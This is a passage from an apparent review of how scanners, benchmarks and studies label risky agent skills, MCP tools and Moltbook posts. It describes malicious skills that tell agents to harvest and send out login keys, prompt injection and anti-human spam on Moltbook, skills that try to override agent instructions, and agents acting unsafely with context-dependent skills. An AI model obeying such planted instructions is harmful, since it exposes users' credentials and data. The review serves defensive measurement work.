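The paper doesn't report how often the two annotators agreed before their discussion, so readers can't tell how many of the 69 flags they initially disagreed on. A scanner with 61% sensitivity against one pair of annotators might do much better or worse against another. Xiong and Zhang kept the original labels, so they could still calculate the agreement rate. They also acknowledge departing from their planned protocol in places.

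### Scanners on skills built to be malicious

Researchers can avoid disputed labels by building the malicious skills themselves. For *AgentTrap*, Zhuang, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested scanners on the skills from 91 malicious and 50 benign tasks. They made 81 of the malicious ones by adding harmful steps to popular, harmless skills, and took the other ten from ClawHub.

| Scanner | Malicious flagged (of 91) | Benign flagged (of 50) |
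|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 0 | 0 |
| Cisco (fixed rules) | 26 | 5 |
| MalBench (fixed rules) | 31 | 7 |
| MalBench (with a language model) | 44 | 3 |
| SkillScan (with a language model) | 50 | 4 |
| AgentTrap's own LLM judge | 80 | 2 |

VirusTotal detected none of the attacks, including those in the ten real skills. Antivirus engines mostly recognise files and code patterns that someone has already reported, so they are likely to miss an attack newly written in plain English. This result is hard to reconcile with VirusTotal flagging 73% of the skills in ClawHub's malicious tier, unless that tier consists largely of known malware or of skills that ClawScan labelled malicious because VirusTotal had flagged them.

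The score of 80 out of 91 for AgentTrap's own judge probably overstates its reliability, because the same team designed the attacks and wrote the judge's prompt, drawing on expert analysis of plausible attacks for both. Different attacks could easily get past the judge more often.

Zhuang and colleagues also spread their malicious cases evenly over 16 kinds of harm, whereas a few kinds dominate on ClawHub. Nearly two-thirds of their cases were malicious, compared with 0.3% on ClawHub. If the best judge's error rates stayed the same on ClawHub, about 15 in every 16 of its flags would be false alarms.

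### What the surrounding code changes

Scanners usually examine a skill on its own, although many skills are part of a larger software project. A skill that handles cloud passwords looks alarming in isolation but unremarkable in a project for managing cloud servers. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) tested how much difference the surrounding project makes, mainly on Skills.sh, a registry of skills stored in public GitHub repositories.

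They first compared five scanners on the 27,111 Skills.sh skills that all five had examined. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them (31%), exactly one flagged 6,032, and all five flagged 33. The paper also reports that at least one scanner flagged 12,004 skills (19.29%) in a larger set of 62,219. That count evidently covers fewer scanners, since the GPT-based scanner alone flagged more than 12,004 skills.

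The share counted as malicious also depends on whether researchers count skills or repositories. Holzbauer and colleagues found that it rose from 19.29% of skills to 45.89% of repositories when they counted a repository as malicious if any skill in it had a flag. Larger repositories give the scanners more chances to flag something.

The date can matter even more. Holzbauer and colleagues report that VirusTotal had flagged 36.2% of the ClawHub skills it scanned (4,421 of 12,213) when they collected their data in early 2026. In the snapshot from the end of May, it had flagged 8.0% (5,225 of 65,640). The number of flagged skills rose slightly while the registry grew several times over. The lower percentage could mean that the new skills were safer, that VirusTotal changed its methods, or that the two teams counted its results differently.

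To test the effect of context, Holzbauer and colleagues took skills that two scanners had both rated high-risk and used a language model to compare each one with the documentation and code around it. Only 15 of 2,887 (0.52%) still looked suspicious. ClawHub's skills weren't part of this test because they have no linked repository.

The test doesn't show that 99.5% of the flags were wrong, because a case counted as suspicious only if the skill matched its repository and the repository looked suspicious. A malicious skill planted in a respectable project would have passed. An attacker could also write documentation to match a harmful skill. The model read at most three code files from each repository, and only the first 100 lines or so of each. Two researchers checked 18 of the flagged repositories by hand and judged them all benign, but with so small a sample, the true share of bad ones could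 be as high as 18%. The test does show that a large share of scanner flags concern behaviour that the surrounding project explains.

A safe skill can also become dangerous after a scanner has cleared it. Skills.sh fetches a skill's files from GitHub when a user installs it and doesn't keep its own copies. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 listed skills that depended on seven abandoned repositories whose names a stranger could register again. One of those skills had 2,032 downloads. Anyone who took over a name could replace the files, and users would still see the verdict on the old ones.

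### Skills that are risky only without permission

*OpenSkillRisk* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) divides risky skills by whether a user's permission could make them acceptable. The benchmark has 139 skills that an agent should always reject and 124 whose risk depends on context. One skill in the first group is presented as a way to set up server monitoring, but its instructions direct the agent to collect login keys and send them out. One in the second group helps write technical guides by sending the material to an outside service, which is acceptable if the user has approved the service but is a leak if the material is confidential and nobody asked the user.

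The split is nearly even because Liu and colleagues sampled the two groups at different rates. They kept all 161 obviously malicious skills for the next stage, but only about a quarter of the 1,618 contextually risky ones. Before sampling, the ratio was about one to ten. They had already removed skills that openly advertise a harmful purpose, so this ratio doesn't describe all risky skills. Still, it suggests that most skills that look useful but carry hidden risks can't be given a fixed label from their files alone.

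Agents also acted unsafely more often with context-dependent skills. Across 15 combinations of model and agent software, they took the unsafe action in 35.6% of context-dependent cases and 22.0% of obviously malicious ones. For skills that collect private data, the rates were 54.8% and 12.8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception, with rates of 33.9% for context-dependent skills and 69.8% for obviously malicious ones.

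Liu and colleagues gave three agents the same context-dependent tasks with and without the risky skills. The agents acted unsafely in 26% to 50% of the tasks with the skills installed, and in 6% to 25% without them. Part of the harm therefore came from the agents, but a label on the skill would attribute all of it to the skill.

Language models proposed the labels in OpenSkillRisk and human experts then audited them, so the labels have the same weakness as ATBench's audited ones. An LLM judge assessed the agents' behaviour. On the context-dependent cases, two other models agreed with it 89.0% and 78.5% of the time about whether the agent had acted dangerously. The second model often didn't open the evidence files, which partly explains its lower agreement.

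### Stakes borrowed from occupations

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, classified 177,436 tools that developers had published for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect agents to outside software. Among other things, it labelled the stakes of what a tool does as low, medium or high.

Each tool's stakes rating comes from an occupation, not from an assessment of the tool itself. A language model matched each tool to one of 18,796 work tasks in O*NET, a US government database of occupations, and the tool received the score of the occupation that performs that task. The score comes from a survey that asks workers how much their decisions affect other people, or their employer's reputation and finances. Scores below 50 out of 100 are low-stakes, 50 to 75 are medium and above 75 are high.

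The last step of this method is perfectly reliable, because anyone who looks up an occupation will find the same score. Its validity is much less certain, because the score describes a job and not a tool. Stein's examples of low-stakes tools include one that grades students in bulk, though students might consider grading high-stakes. Conversely, a tool that processes medical images can receive a score based on the stakes of a doctor's decisions. Stein acknowledges that tools in high-stakes occupations typically support the less consequential parts of the work, and calls the absolute scores "meaningless and imprecise", which makes the cutoffs at 50 and 75 hard to defend.

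Stein did check several other labels against people with graduate degrees in machine learning, who worked without seeing the model's answers.

| Label | People's agreement with the model | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Broad field of work, for single tools | 74% | 0.57 |
| Broad field of work, for bundles of tools | 78% | 0.32 |
| Whether a tool reads, reasons or acts | 81% | 0.7 |
| Narrow or general purpose | 72% | 0.3 |
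| How independently it can make payments | 83% | 0.42 |

People agreed fairly well about whether a tool can act, which supports the study's finding that action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads in 16 months. Stein reports no direct check of the stakes label. That label depends on matching tools to specific tasks, which Stein considers less reliable than matching them to broad fields. Two language models agreed on the task matches less than 70% of the time. The finding that most action tools serve medium-stakes occupations may well hold broadly, but the label is weak evidence about any particular tool.

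### What a single verdict discards

A verdict can leave out a lot of information about a skill. The ClawHub skill granola, for example, copies a user's meeting notes to local files by reusing the login from the notes app. ClawScan rated it clean, but SkillSpector gave it a risk score of 100, when the average was 22 for clean skills and 59 for suspicious ones. Koc and colleagues think both results are correct. The skill does what it promises, which involves giving an agent access to private meetings. A user who sees only "clean" doesn't learn about that access. SkillSpector raised a warning about 13,633 clean skills, nearly a third of that tier.

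The other skill controls Roku television devices, and its author is a known OpenClaw maintainer. ClawScan rated it suspicious because it can also take commands through the messaging app Telegram and another channel on the same computer, but discloses little about this and sets no clear limit on who may send them. Koc and colleagues regard the skill as genuine and well-meant. Another skill, agent-tinman, received the same label after a VirusTotal detection and signs that it tried to override the agent's instructions.

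Even the malicious tier is mixed. It includes a browser-automation skill that openly advertises ways past tests meant to block bots. The skill may not harm the person who installs it, and antivirus companies might class similar software as a hacking tool or an unwanted program.

The kind of risk matters as well as the amount. Koc and colleagues point out that SkillSpector's warnings about data leaving the computer were more numerous among clean skills (1,196) than suspicious ones (996), since an email summariser has to send its summaries somewhere. There were more clean skills overall, so the warning was a little less common among them (2.9% against 3.9%). Warnings about dangerous code execution, however, were about seven times as common among suspicious skills (5.2% against 0.7%). A data-flow warning is therefore a much weaker indicator of the verdict than a code-execution warning, and a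 user who sees only "suspicious" can't tell which of them applies.

Koc and colleagues suggest that a future set of human labels should record a skill's purpose, behaviour, privileges, handling of secrets and outside connections separately, and derive the verdict from those. Granola and the Roku controller would then both be recorded as having a clear purpose, granola with broad access and the Roku controller with poor disclosure. A researcher studying which skills give agents the most access would count granola, which they would miss if they searched only the suspicious and malicious tiers.

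## One agent network measured with different labels

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. It is modelled on Reddit, with posts, comments and votes in topic communities, and its agents typically run on OpenClaw. Once an owner installs the Moltbook skill, the agent regularly downloads a checklist from the site and works through it. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) collected 1.3 million posts from the first 40 days.

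The posts are public, and several teams have labelled them, often covering the same days but using different definitions of what is worrying. The headline shares they report range from 2.6% to 52.5%.

### Agreement before and after a codebook

The best-documented labels come from *Humans welcome to observe* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The team, at the German cybersecurity centre CISPA, collected 44,411 posts published before 1 February and drew 381 at random. Two annotators with research experience in AI gave each sampled post one of nine topics and one of five toxicity levels. They first labelled 100 posts, discussed their disagreements and wrote a codebook, then relabelled the same 100 before labelling the rest.

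| Round | Kappa for topic | Kappa for toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| 100 posts, before the codebook | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| The same 100 posts, with the codebook | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| The remaining posts, with the codebook | 0.80 | 0.71 |

The annotators could tell what a post was about without much guidance, but they needed written rules to agree on how toxic it was. The 0.71 is the most useful toxicity figure because the annotators had not discussed those posts beforehand. But it comes from two people who wrote the rules together, and a new pair with only the codebook might agree less.

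GPT-5.2 then labelled 44,376 posts, the whole collection except for a few it could not process. It had matched the human labels on the 381 posts with 91.86% accuracy, but Jiang and colleagues don't say whether that figure is for topic, toxicity or both. If it is for toxicity, it should be compared with the roughly 73% that calling every post safe would have scored. The sample probably contained only five or six posts at the most serious level, far too few to test the model at that level.

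### Four shares from one set of labels

| Level | What it covers | Share of posts | Share at this level or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Normal discussion | 73.01% | 100% |
| Edgy | Irony, exaggeration or mild provocation without harm | 8.41% | 26.99% |
| Toxic | Harassment, insults, hate speech | 10.44% | 18.58% |
| Manipulative | Fear appeals, anti-human rhetoric, demands for obedience | 6.71% | 8.14% |
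| Malicious | Scams, privacy leaks, instructions for abuse | 1.43% | 1.43% |

The "harmful" share of Moltbook posts can therefore be 26.99%, 18.58%, 8.14% or 1.43% with the same labels, depending on which levels are counted as harmful. Jiang and colleagues count the top three levels when they track harm by the hour. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (Jose, Nair and Greenstadt, 2026) cites their study as finding that 27% of posts were harmful. That figure includes 3,733 edgy posts, which the codebook defines as harmless.

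The order of the levels is also debatable. One of the codebook's examples of manipulation is a post inviting readers to join a joke religion, the "Church of MEOWL", whose members will be spared when Skynet rises. The codebook ranks this post above hate speech, so the 8.14% figure includes it but excludes hate speech.

### One hour of spam

Of the 8,244 posts labelled toxic or worse, 4,995 appeared in one hour on the afternoon of 31 January. *When Agents Talk* (2026), a report by the AI security company 10a Labs, attributes the surge to spam. An account called Hackerclaw published 4,999 posts in one minute, all with a slogan ending "AI Agents United – No more humans", and a second spam campaign began within half an hour. Without that hour, the share of posts labelled toxic or worse falls from 18.58% to 8.8%.

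GPT-5.2 also labelled near-identical posts in the flood inconsistently. Jiang and colleagues found 4,535 such posts by Hackerclaw, nearly all of them made in that hour according to 10a Labs' timings. GPT-5.2 labelled 3,987 of the hour's posts toxic, but only about 3,000 posts in that hour were not Hackerclaw's copies of the slogan. At least 900 copies must therefore have been labelled toxic, and at least 450 must have received a different label. The codebook lists anti-human rhetoric under manipulation. If GPT-5.2 had given every copy that label, the share of posts rated manipulative or worse would have been at least 10%, rather than 8.14%.

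Duplicates also make the agreement figures harder to interpret. A random sample of 381 posts would contain about 39 copies of the slogan, so one decision about how to label it would count about 39 times. In the pilot, about ten of the 100 posts would have been copies. If the annotators used the five levels in about the same proportions as GPT-5.2, the rise in kappa from 0.44 to 0.75 means about 14 fewer disagreements. Agreeing on how to label the slogan could account for most of that reduction.

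### Three figures near 18%

10a Labs classified 228,684 posts from 28 January to 13 February and found 18.28% toxic, manipulative or malicious. Its definitions and total are almost the same as CISPA's, but its breakdown is very different.

| Label | CISPA, all posts | CISPA, without the flood hour | 10a Labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 10.44% | 1.8% | 3.7% |
| Manipulative | 6.71% | 5.4% | 12.88% |
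| Malicious | 1.43% | 1.6% | 1.48% |
| Total | 18.58% | 8.8% | 18.28% |

The 10a Labs total includes 0.22% of posts that its model labelled harmful without assigning a type. The two spam campaigns contributed at most 7,179 of the 41,793 harmful posts 10a Labs counted, so its harmful share would still be at least 15.6% without them. The two totals match only because the flood made up a large part of CISPA's small collection, while 10a Labs found far more manipulation.

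Posts may have become more manipulative in February, or 10a Labs' model may have applied the label more freely. The company's review somewhat supports the second explanation. Its experts checked about 400 of the model's labels, disagreed most often about manipulation, and warned that the category might include too much. They report no agreement figure. A security specialist also reviewed the posts the model flagged as malicious. That review could catch false alarms but not attacks the model missed.

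In *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, Manik and Wang (2026) report a similar figure, finding "action-inducing" language in 18.4% of 39,026 posts. A post counted if it contained even one word such as "do", "use", "run" or "should", so "Do you use Python?" would count. Manik and Wang say that they did not try to infer harmful intent, but they call the measure a risk score, and a reader could easily take it as a third confirmation that nearly a fifth of Moltbook is dangerous.

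As with tier sizes, equal totals don't show that two teams chose the same items. If each flagged 180 of the same 1,000 posts, they could have anywhere from none to all 180 in common.

Two sentiment analyses produced nearly reversed shares of positive and neutral posts. Riegler and Gautam (2026), in *Risk Assessment Report*, rated 66.6% of posts positive and 19.1% neutral, while Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026), in *The Moltbook Files*, rated 66.6% neutral and 19.5% positive. Riegler and Gautam averaged two word-scoring tools and called a post neutral only if it scored within 0.1 of zero. Brach and colleagues used a trained classifier with five categories.

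### One term, several counts

Studies that use the same term for a threat can also report very different rates. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in text so that an agent reading it will follow them. Riegler and Gautam found it in 2.6% of posts. *Behind the Prompt*, by Zerhoudi and colleagues, found "injection-related content" in 1.5%, a phrase that could include warnings about the technique. *Agents in the Wild*, by Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), counted 15,915 attacks in posts and comments, of which 3.7% were prompt injection. Even if all of those were in posts, they would make up only about 0.4% of posts. But Zhang and colleagues put most attacks in a separate category, "API injection", while Riegler and Gautam's main example of prompt injection tells agents to make API calls, so the two teams may have labelled similar posts differently.

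The best-known figure, 52.5% of posts labelled as displaying a "desire for self-improvement", comes from an analysis that a researcher posted online in early 2026. The researcher asked a small language model whether each of 1,000 posts displayed any of 48 safety-relevant traits, and this was the most common. The label is broad enough that it might well cover an agent asking for debugging tips. A commenter objected to the forced yes/no answers and recommended having the model give a score, then choosing a cutoff. When the researcher reran the test with other models, the results for several traits, including self-improvement, changed by about 20–30%. The researcher withdrew the results as uninterpretable and said that a day spent building a labelled test set would have caught the problem.

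Labels can also drift when one team reuses another's. *Form Without Function* uses CISPA's five levels and 44,376 labelled posts to label 2.49 million posts and comments. It groups the CISPA posts at each level into 20 clusters by meaning, then gives each new item the level of the nearest cluster. It labels 27.6% of items toxic or worse and 7.2% malicious, five times CISPA's malicious share. Among items about economics, the malicious share rises from 6.34% to 48.46%.

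Later dates and the inclusion of comments may explain some of this increase. The method probably explains some too, because it gives the 633 malicious posts as many clusters as the 32,399 safe ones, which makes it easier for an ordinary item to land near a rare label. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues report no accuracy check on the extended labels. They also describe the original 44,376 labels as the work of two human experts, although people assigned only 381 of them.

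### Separating samples from definitions

| Study | Posts and dates in 2026 | What counted | Who or what labelled | Check against people | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | 44,376; 27–31 January | Toxic, manipulative or malicious | GPT-5.2 | 381 posts; 91.86% accuracy | 18.58% |
| 10a Labs | 228,684; 28 January–13 February | Toxic, manipulative or malicious | Language model | About 400 posts; no figure | 18.28% |
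| Zerhoudi and colleagues, *Behind the Prompt* | 370,737; 28 January–8 February | Adversarial content | Classifier, details left to the code | No figure | 12.8% |
| Manik and Wang | 39,026; dates not given | Any instruction-like word | Word list | None reported | 18.4% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 137,485; 28 January–5 February | Any safety-related theme | Keywords | None reported | 28.7% |
| Riegler and Gautam | 19,802; 28–31 January | Prompt injection | Text patterns | None reported | 2.6% |
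| Jose and colleagues | 673,127; up to 5 March | Propaganda | GPT-4o-mini | 400 posts; kappa 0.64 and 0.67 | 6.3% |
| *Form Without Function* | 394,221, plus 2.1 million comments; 27 January–9 March | Toxic, manipulative or malicious | Similarity to CISPA's labelled posts | None reported | 27.6% |
| Withdrawn online analysis | 1,000; up to 31 January | Desire for self-improvement | Small language model | None | 52.5% |

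Differences within one study can't come from dates or sampling, because the posts are the same. In CISPA's data, moving the cutoff changes the harmful share by a factor of 19. Zhang and colleagues report that 28.7% of posts touch on safety, 7.53% fall under "harmful behaviors" and 0.47% are anti-human. *Behind the Prompt* reports that 26.8% of posts disclose private information, 12.8% contain adversarial content and 1.5% involve injection.

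Under the same definition, the result still depends on which posts are sampled. Leaving out one hour of posts cuts CISPA's share by about half, though changing the cutoff has a much larger effect.

The collections also differ in coverage, even when their dates are similar. Brach and colleagues gathered 232,000 posts from the first 12 days and aimed for nearly complete coverage. Over almost the same period, Zerhoudi and colleagues gathered 370,737 and estimated that this was about half of the total. Riegler and Gautam found 506 injection posts up to 31 January, although 10a Labs found 1,884 in a single campaign that day. Riegler and Gautam's archive held less than half of the posts on the site, so it probably missed most of the campaign. Zhang and colleagues used the same archive and found only 646 anti-human posts, far fewer than Hackerclaw published in a minute. Either the archive missed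 Hackerclaw's posts too or Zhang and colleagues' keywords did not match "No more humans".

Results also depend on when the data was collected, because Moltbook kept changing its rules. On 14 February it banned cryptocurrency promotion from its largest community, and the number of such posts there fell by 83%. After another rule change on 25 February, their share of the community's posts rebounded from 15.1% to 53.1%. A team that treats token promotion as a scam would get very different results in different weeks, even if it labelled posts consistently.

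These shares don't show whether Moltbook is unusually hostile. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) found that Moltbook scored lower on an automated toxicity measure than human discussion on Reddit did.

### What a shared labelled sample would settle

The published estimate that propaganda makes up 6.3% of Moltbook posts could be too high or much too low, even though the model's validation scores are respectable. Jose and colleagues chose their 400 test posts according to the label the model had given them. If half of those posts were labelled propaganda, the reported kappas mean that the model and an expert disagreed on about 17% of the 400. If every disagreement was a false alarm, the true share is about 4%. If half the disagreements were propaganda that the model missed, the true share is about 21%, because the miss rate would apply to the much larger number of posts that the model labelled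 as not propaganda. Readers need the counts of each kind of error to tell whether 6.3% is too high or too low.

The same problem can occur on human platforms. In *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), a Claude Haiku model flagged 22.3% of 1.25 million comments on news sites, but its kappa with human labels was 0.25. The published error rates imply that people had cleared more than three-quarters of the comments it flagged.

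10a Labs could start the comparison by running its classifier on the labelled posts that Jiang and colleagues have released. If the classifier labelled about twice as many January posts manipulative as GPT-5.2 did, the difference between the studies would come mainly from labelling. If the two models agreed, the posts must have changed in February.

The teams would need new human labels to find out which model is closer to human judgement. They could merge duplicates, draw several hundred posts and have new annotators label them independently under each team's codebook. Disagreement between annotators using the same codebook would show where its rules are unclear, and changes in the same annotators' answers between codebooks would show how far the definitions diverge. Each team could then run its model or word list on the same posts and publish its sensitivity and specificity. As with agent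 logs, the sample should include extra flagged posts, because a random one would need about 7,000 posts to include 100 malicious ones.

The teams would also need to agree on how to count a flood of posts from one account. Hackerclaw was one of more than 12,000 active agents, but it produced about a tenth of CISPA's posts. Counting posts makes sense in a study of what agents are likely to read on the site, but a study of how many agents misbehave should count accounts, so Hackerclaw's flood would count once.

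## How the choice of tiers changes which capabilities appear to spread

In their study of how capabilities spread on Moltbook, Zerhoudi and colleagues counted agents instead of posts, so spam from a single account could barely affect their results. The results depend much more on how the team sorted the 47 capabilities it searched for into tiers. References to dual-use capabilities appeared to spread fastest, followed by benign and then risky ones. The published figures are detailed enough to estimate what the results would have been if a few capabilities had been in other tiers.

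### How the estimate works

Over 12 days, the team's keyword patterns found at least one of the 47 capabilities in posts by 18,350 agents in 1,818 communities. The paper names only six of the capabilities and points to a public repository for the data and analysis code. It gives no figure for agreement on the tiers.

Zerhoudi and colleagues then treated mentions like an infection and estimated a basic reproduction number (R0), which for a disease is the number of new cases that one case causes in a fully susceptible population. They used a susceptible-infected-susceptible (SIS) model, in which a case can recover and catch the infection again. A community becomes active when an agent there mentions a capability, and susceptible again when the discussion stops. For each tier they calculated

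R0 = 1 / (1 − f)

where f is the share of the 18,350 agents that had mentioned anything in the tier by the end of the 12 days. For dual-use capabilities f was 71.7%, so R0 is 1 / 0.283, or 3.53. The paper doesn't print the other two shares, but they follow from the formula.

| Tier | Capabilities | Share of agents (f) | R0 | R0 if f is a share of all 46,872 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-use | 11 | 71.7% | 3.53 | 1.39 |
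| Benign | 29 | 57.1% | 2.33 | 1.29 |
| Risky | 7 | 20.6% | 1.26 | 1.09 |

R0 here is calculated from f alone, so it is the share of agents on a different scale. This scale exaggerates differences between high values of f. A rise in f from 10% to 20% moves R0 from 1.11 to 1.25, while a rise from 70% to 80% moves it from 3.33 to 5.

In epidemiology, an R0 above 1 means that an outbreak can grow, but here it means only that someone mentioned a capability. Zerhoudi and colleagues concede that any adoption gives a value above 1 "by construction", and say that the differences between tiers are what matter. But they also present R0 staying above 1 in both halves of the 12 days as a robustness check, even though any tier with mentions would pass it.

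The estimates also depend on the denominator of f. The team compares its R0 values with that of seasonal influenza, which is 1.2 to 1.4. The dual-use R0 is far above that range if f is a share of the agents that mentioned any capability, but within it if f is a share of all agents. The smaller denominator also makes each tier's result depend on the keywords in the other tiers. If the team had added a popular benign tool to its list, and this had brought in 5,000 agents that had mentioned none of the original 47, the dual-use share would have fallen from 71.7% to 56.3% and its R0 from 3.53 to 2.29, even though agents wrote the same things about dual-use capabilities.

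### Current and cumulative shares

The formula resembles a standard result for SIS models. *Patterns of genetic variation in populations of infectious agents* gives that result as i = 1 − 1/R0, where i is the share of the population infected once the epidemic reaches a steady state. This rearranges to R0 = 1 / (1 − i). However, i includes only those infected at one moment, while the Moltbook share includes every agent that had ever mentioned a capability, even those that had long since moved on.

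The difference can be large. Suppose a topic has a true R0 of 1.25, so that in the steady state 20% of agents are discussing it at any moment, and each agent stays interested for two days on average. Because agents keep dropping the topic while others take it up, about 62% of agents will have discussed it at least once within 6 days, and about 82% within 12 days. Putting those shares into the formula gives R0 values of 2.6 and 5.6, although the true R0 is still 1.25. A longer study would give an even higher value.

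Zerhoudi and colleagues call their formula an attack-rate formula. *Epidemic Percolation Networks, Epidemic Outcomes, and Interventions* defines the attack rate as the share of a population infected during an epidemic, in models where people who recover can't catch the disease again. The simplest textbook relation for a completed epidemic of that kind is R0 = −ln(1 − f) / f, where f is the attack rate. With the Moltbook shares, it gives 1.76 for dual-use, 1.48 for benign and 1.12 for risky capabilities. The order is the same as in the published values, but the dual-use value is half the published one.

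Even with current shares, the SIS relation would be only approximate for a site divided into communities. Khong, Su and Georgiou (2025), in *Long-term susceptible fractions in networked epidemic models*, show that the steady-state share of susceptibles equals 1/R0 when everyone mixes in a single group. For a network of groups, the result guarantees only that at least one group has a share no higher than 1/R0. According to *The Failure of R 0*, a disease with an R0 above 1 can fail to persist when it has to spread between places.

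The model also describes communities becoming active, while f is a share of agents. For prompt injection, the paper reports that 1,586 of the 18,350 agents (8.6%) mentioned it, which gives the published R0 of 1.09. It also reports that the subject came up in 288 of the 1,818 communities (15.8%), which would give 1.19. Zerhoudi and colleagues interpret the 1.09 as meaning that new communities take up the subject faster than old ones drop it, but the calculation uses no data on communities dropping subjects.

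It isn't clear that dual-use references spread faster than the others, rather than just further. The paper reports that capability references doubled every 11.5 to 13.0 hours. If that range covers all three tiers, they grew at nearly the same speed. In an SIS model, R0 is 1 plus the growth rate times the average duration of an infection. If mentions in every tier stayed active for a day, those doubling times would put all three R0s between 2.28 and 2.45. The paper says that its two methods agree for intervals of 5 to 39 hours between one case and the next, but one growth rate can fit very different R0s across so wide a range of intervals. Moltbook was also new and growing quickly, so mentions of almost anything would have multiplied.

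### Moving one capability

An agent counts towards a tier if it mentions any of the tier's capabilities. Adding a capability to a tier therefore cannot lower the tier's R0, and removing one cannot raise it.

If 40% of the agents mention a dual-use capability such as trading, and a stricter team labels it risky, the effect depends on what else those agents mention. The new risky share ranges from 40% (R0 of 1.67) if everyone in the old risky tier also mentions trading to 60.6% (R0 of 2.54) if none of them do. The dual-use share stays at 71.7% (R0 of 3.53) if every agent that mentions trading also mentions another dual-use capability, and falls to 31.7% (R0 of 1.46) if none does. Risky capabilities could therefore appear to spread faster than dual-use ones.

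The true result would probably lie between these extremes. If mentions of different capabilities were statistically independent, the two tiers would almost tie, at 2.12 for dual-use and 2.10 for risky. But active agents probably mention many capabilities, and that overlap would tend to keep dual-use ahead. A single capability could not reverse the order of these two tiers, whatever the overlap, if fewer than about a quarter of agents mention it.

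Dual-use's lead over benign is much less secure. Moving one capability from dual-use to benign could reverse their order if as few as 7.3% of agents mention it, or about 19% if mentions of different capabilities are independent. The 11 dual-use capabilities together reach 71.7% of agents, so at least one must reach 6.5%, and the most popular one almost certainly reaches far more. Automation is an obvious candidate to move to benign.

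A tier's R0 also depends on how many capabilities it contains. If mentions of different capabilities are independent, the tier's R0 is the product of its capabilities' R0s, because an agent is outside the tier only if it mentions none of them. If the capabilities within each tier were also equally popular, each capability would have the following R0.

| Tier | Capabilities | R0 of the tier | R0 of each capability |
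|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-use | 11 | 3.53 | 1.12 |
| Benign | 29 | 2.33 | 1.03 |
| Risky | 7 | 1.26 | 1.03 |

On these assumptions, benign and risky capabilities are about equally popular, and the benign tier has a higher R0 because it contains four times as many capabilities. Any seven benign capabilities would have a combined R0 of about 1.23, just below the 1.26 for the seven risky ones. Real capabilities surely vary in popularity, but the published results can't rule out that the difference in R0 between the two tiers comes entirely from the number of capabilities in each.

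Merging the benign and dual-use tiers would produce an R0 of at least 4.85. Each of the 18,350 agents mentions at least one capability, so an agent that mentions nothing benign or dual-use must mention something risky. At most 20.6% of agents can fit that description. Putting all 47 capabilities in one tier would make f equal to 100%, and the formula would divide by zero.

Injection is the only capability for which the paper gives enough detail to estimate how moving it to another tier would change R0. It accounts for 1,586 agents, about 42% of the risky tier. If the team had called it dual-use, because defenders discuss it as well as attackers, the risky tier's R0 could have fallen by as much as 0.12, to 1.14, and the dual-use tier's could have risen by as much as 1.55, to 5.08.

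The team's confidence intervals don't include this uncertainty because they come from resampling the data 1,000 times with the tiers fixed. If agents are treated as independent, a rough interval for the dual-use R0 is only about 3.45 to 3.61. With 18,350 agents, each tier's share can be estimated very precisely, but a claim about dual-use capabilities in general is based on 11 examples that one team chose.

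### Whether the spread resists suppression

Zerhoudi and colleagues also conclude that the spread of capability references is hard to suppress, because R0 stayed above 1 in every scenario they modelled. By their formula, cutting transmission by a share X lowers R0 to R0 × (1 − X). A 30% cut should therefore give an R0 of 2.47 for dual-use capabilities, but they report 2.01.

The printed value matches a different calculation, which reduces f by 30% and puts the result into the original formula. The dual-use share falls from 71.7% to 50.2%, and 1 / (1 − 0.502) is 2.01. For the most extreme scenario, a 70% cut with faster recovery, all three printed values match a calculation that reduces f to 15% of its original size. The table's values for the stated rule do not appear in the paper but come from applying that rule to the paper's published R0s.

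| Tier | No cut | 30% cut, stated rule | 30% cut, shrinking f | 70% cut, stated rule | 70% cut with faster recovery, as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-use | 3.53 | 2.47 | 2.01 | 1.06 | 1.12 |
| Benign | 2.33 | 1.63 | 1.67 | 0.70 | 1.09 |
| Risky | 1.26 | 0.88 | 1.17 | 0.38 | 1.03 |

Shrinking f can never bring R0 below 1, because 1 / (1 − f) exceeds 1 for every positive f, so even a 99.9% cut would appear to fail. Under the stated rule, however, a 30% cut is enough for risky capabilities and a 70% cut for benign ones. Dual-use capabilities would need a cut of just under 72%, or a smaller cut with faster recovery. The finding that no tier can be suppressed therefore seems to come from the method of calculation.

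The corrected numbers aren't good evidence that a 30% cut would work either. They still start from R0s that measure how many agents mentioned something, so a moderator could learn little from them about how much to restrict risky posts.

### Timing

The paper's best evidence of spreading comes from a shuffling test rather than from R0. If agents pick up a subject from one another, mentions of it should follow each other more closely than they would by chance. Zerhoudi and colleagues shuffled the mentions' timestamps 1,000 times, without changing which agent posted in which community, and compared the results with the real data.

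Dual-use mentions showed a strong timing pattern (z = 9.07, p < 0.001), benign mentions showed a weaker one (z = 2.44, p = 0.005), and risky mentions showed none (p = 0.993). The test appears to be one-sided, which would mean that about 99% of the shuffled risky mentions looked more like spread than the real ones did. The study reports an R0 of 1.26 for risky capabilities and describes this as endemic spread, but its timing test showed no sign that they spread.

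The positive results could also arise because agents all reacted to the same news or because their operators gave them similar instructions, as the team acknowledges. A pattern of a given strength is easier to detect in a tier with more mentions, so part of the difference between the tiers may come from their size. This test also used the tiers, so moving a capability with a strong pattern, such as a heavily promoted trading tool, to another tier could change which tiers pass.

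### Correcting for label errors

So far the keyword patterns have been taken as accurate, but they will miss some agents that discuss a capability and wrongly count others. If a team knows how often each happens, it can correct the share with a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published for medical screening in 1978:

corrected share = (measured share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

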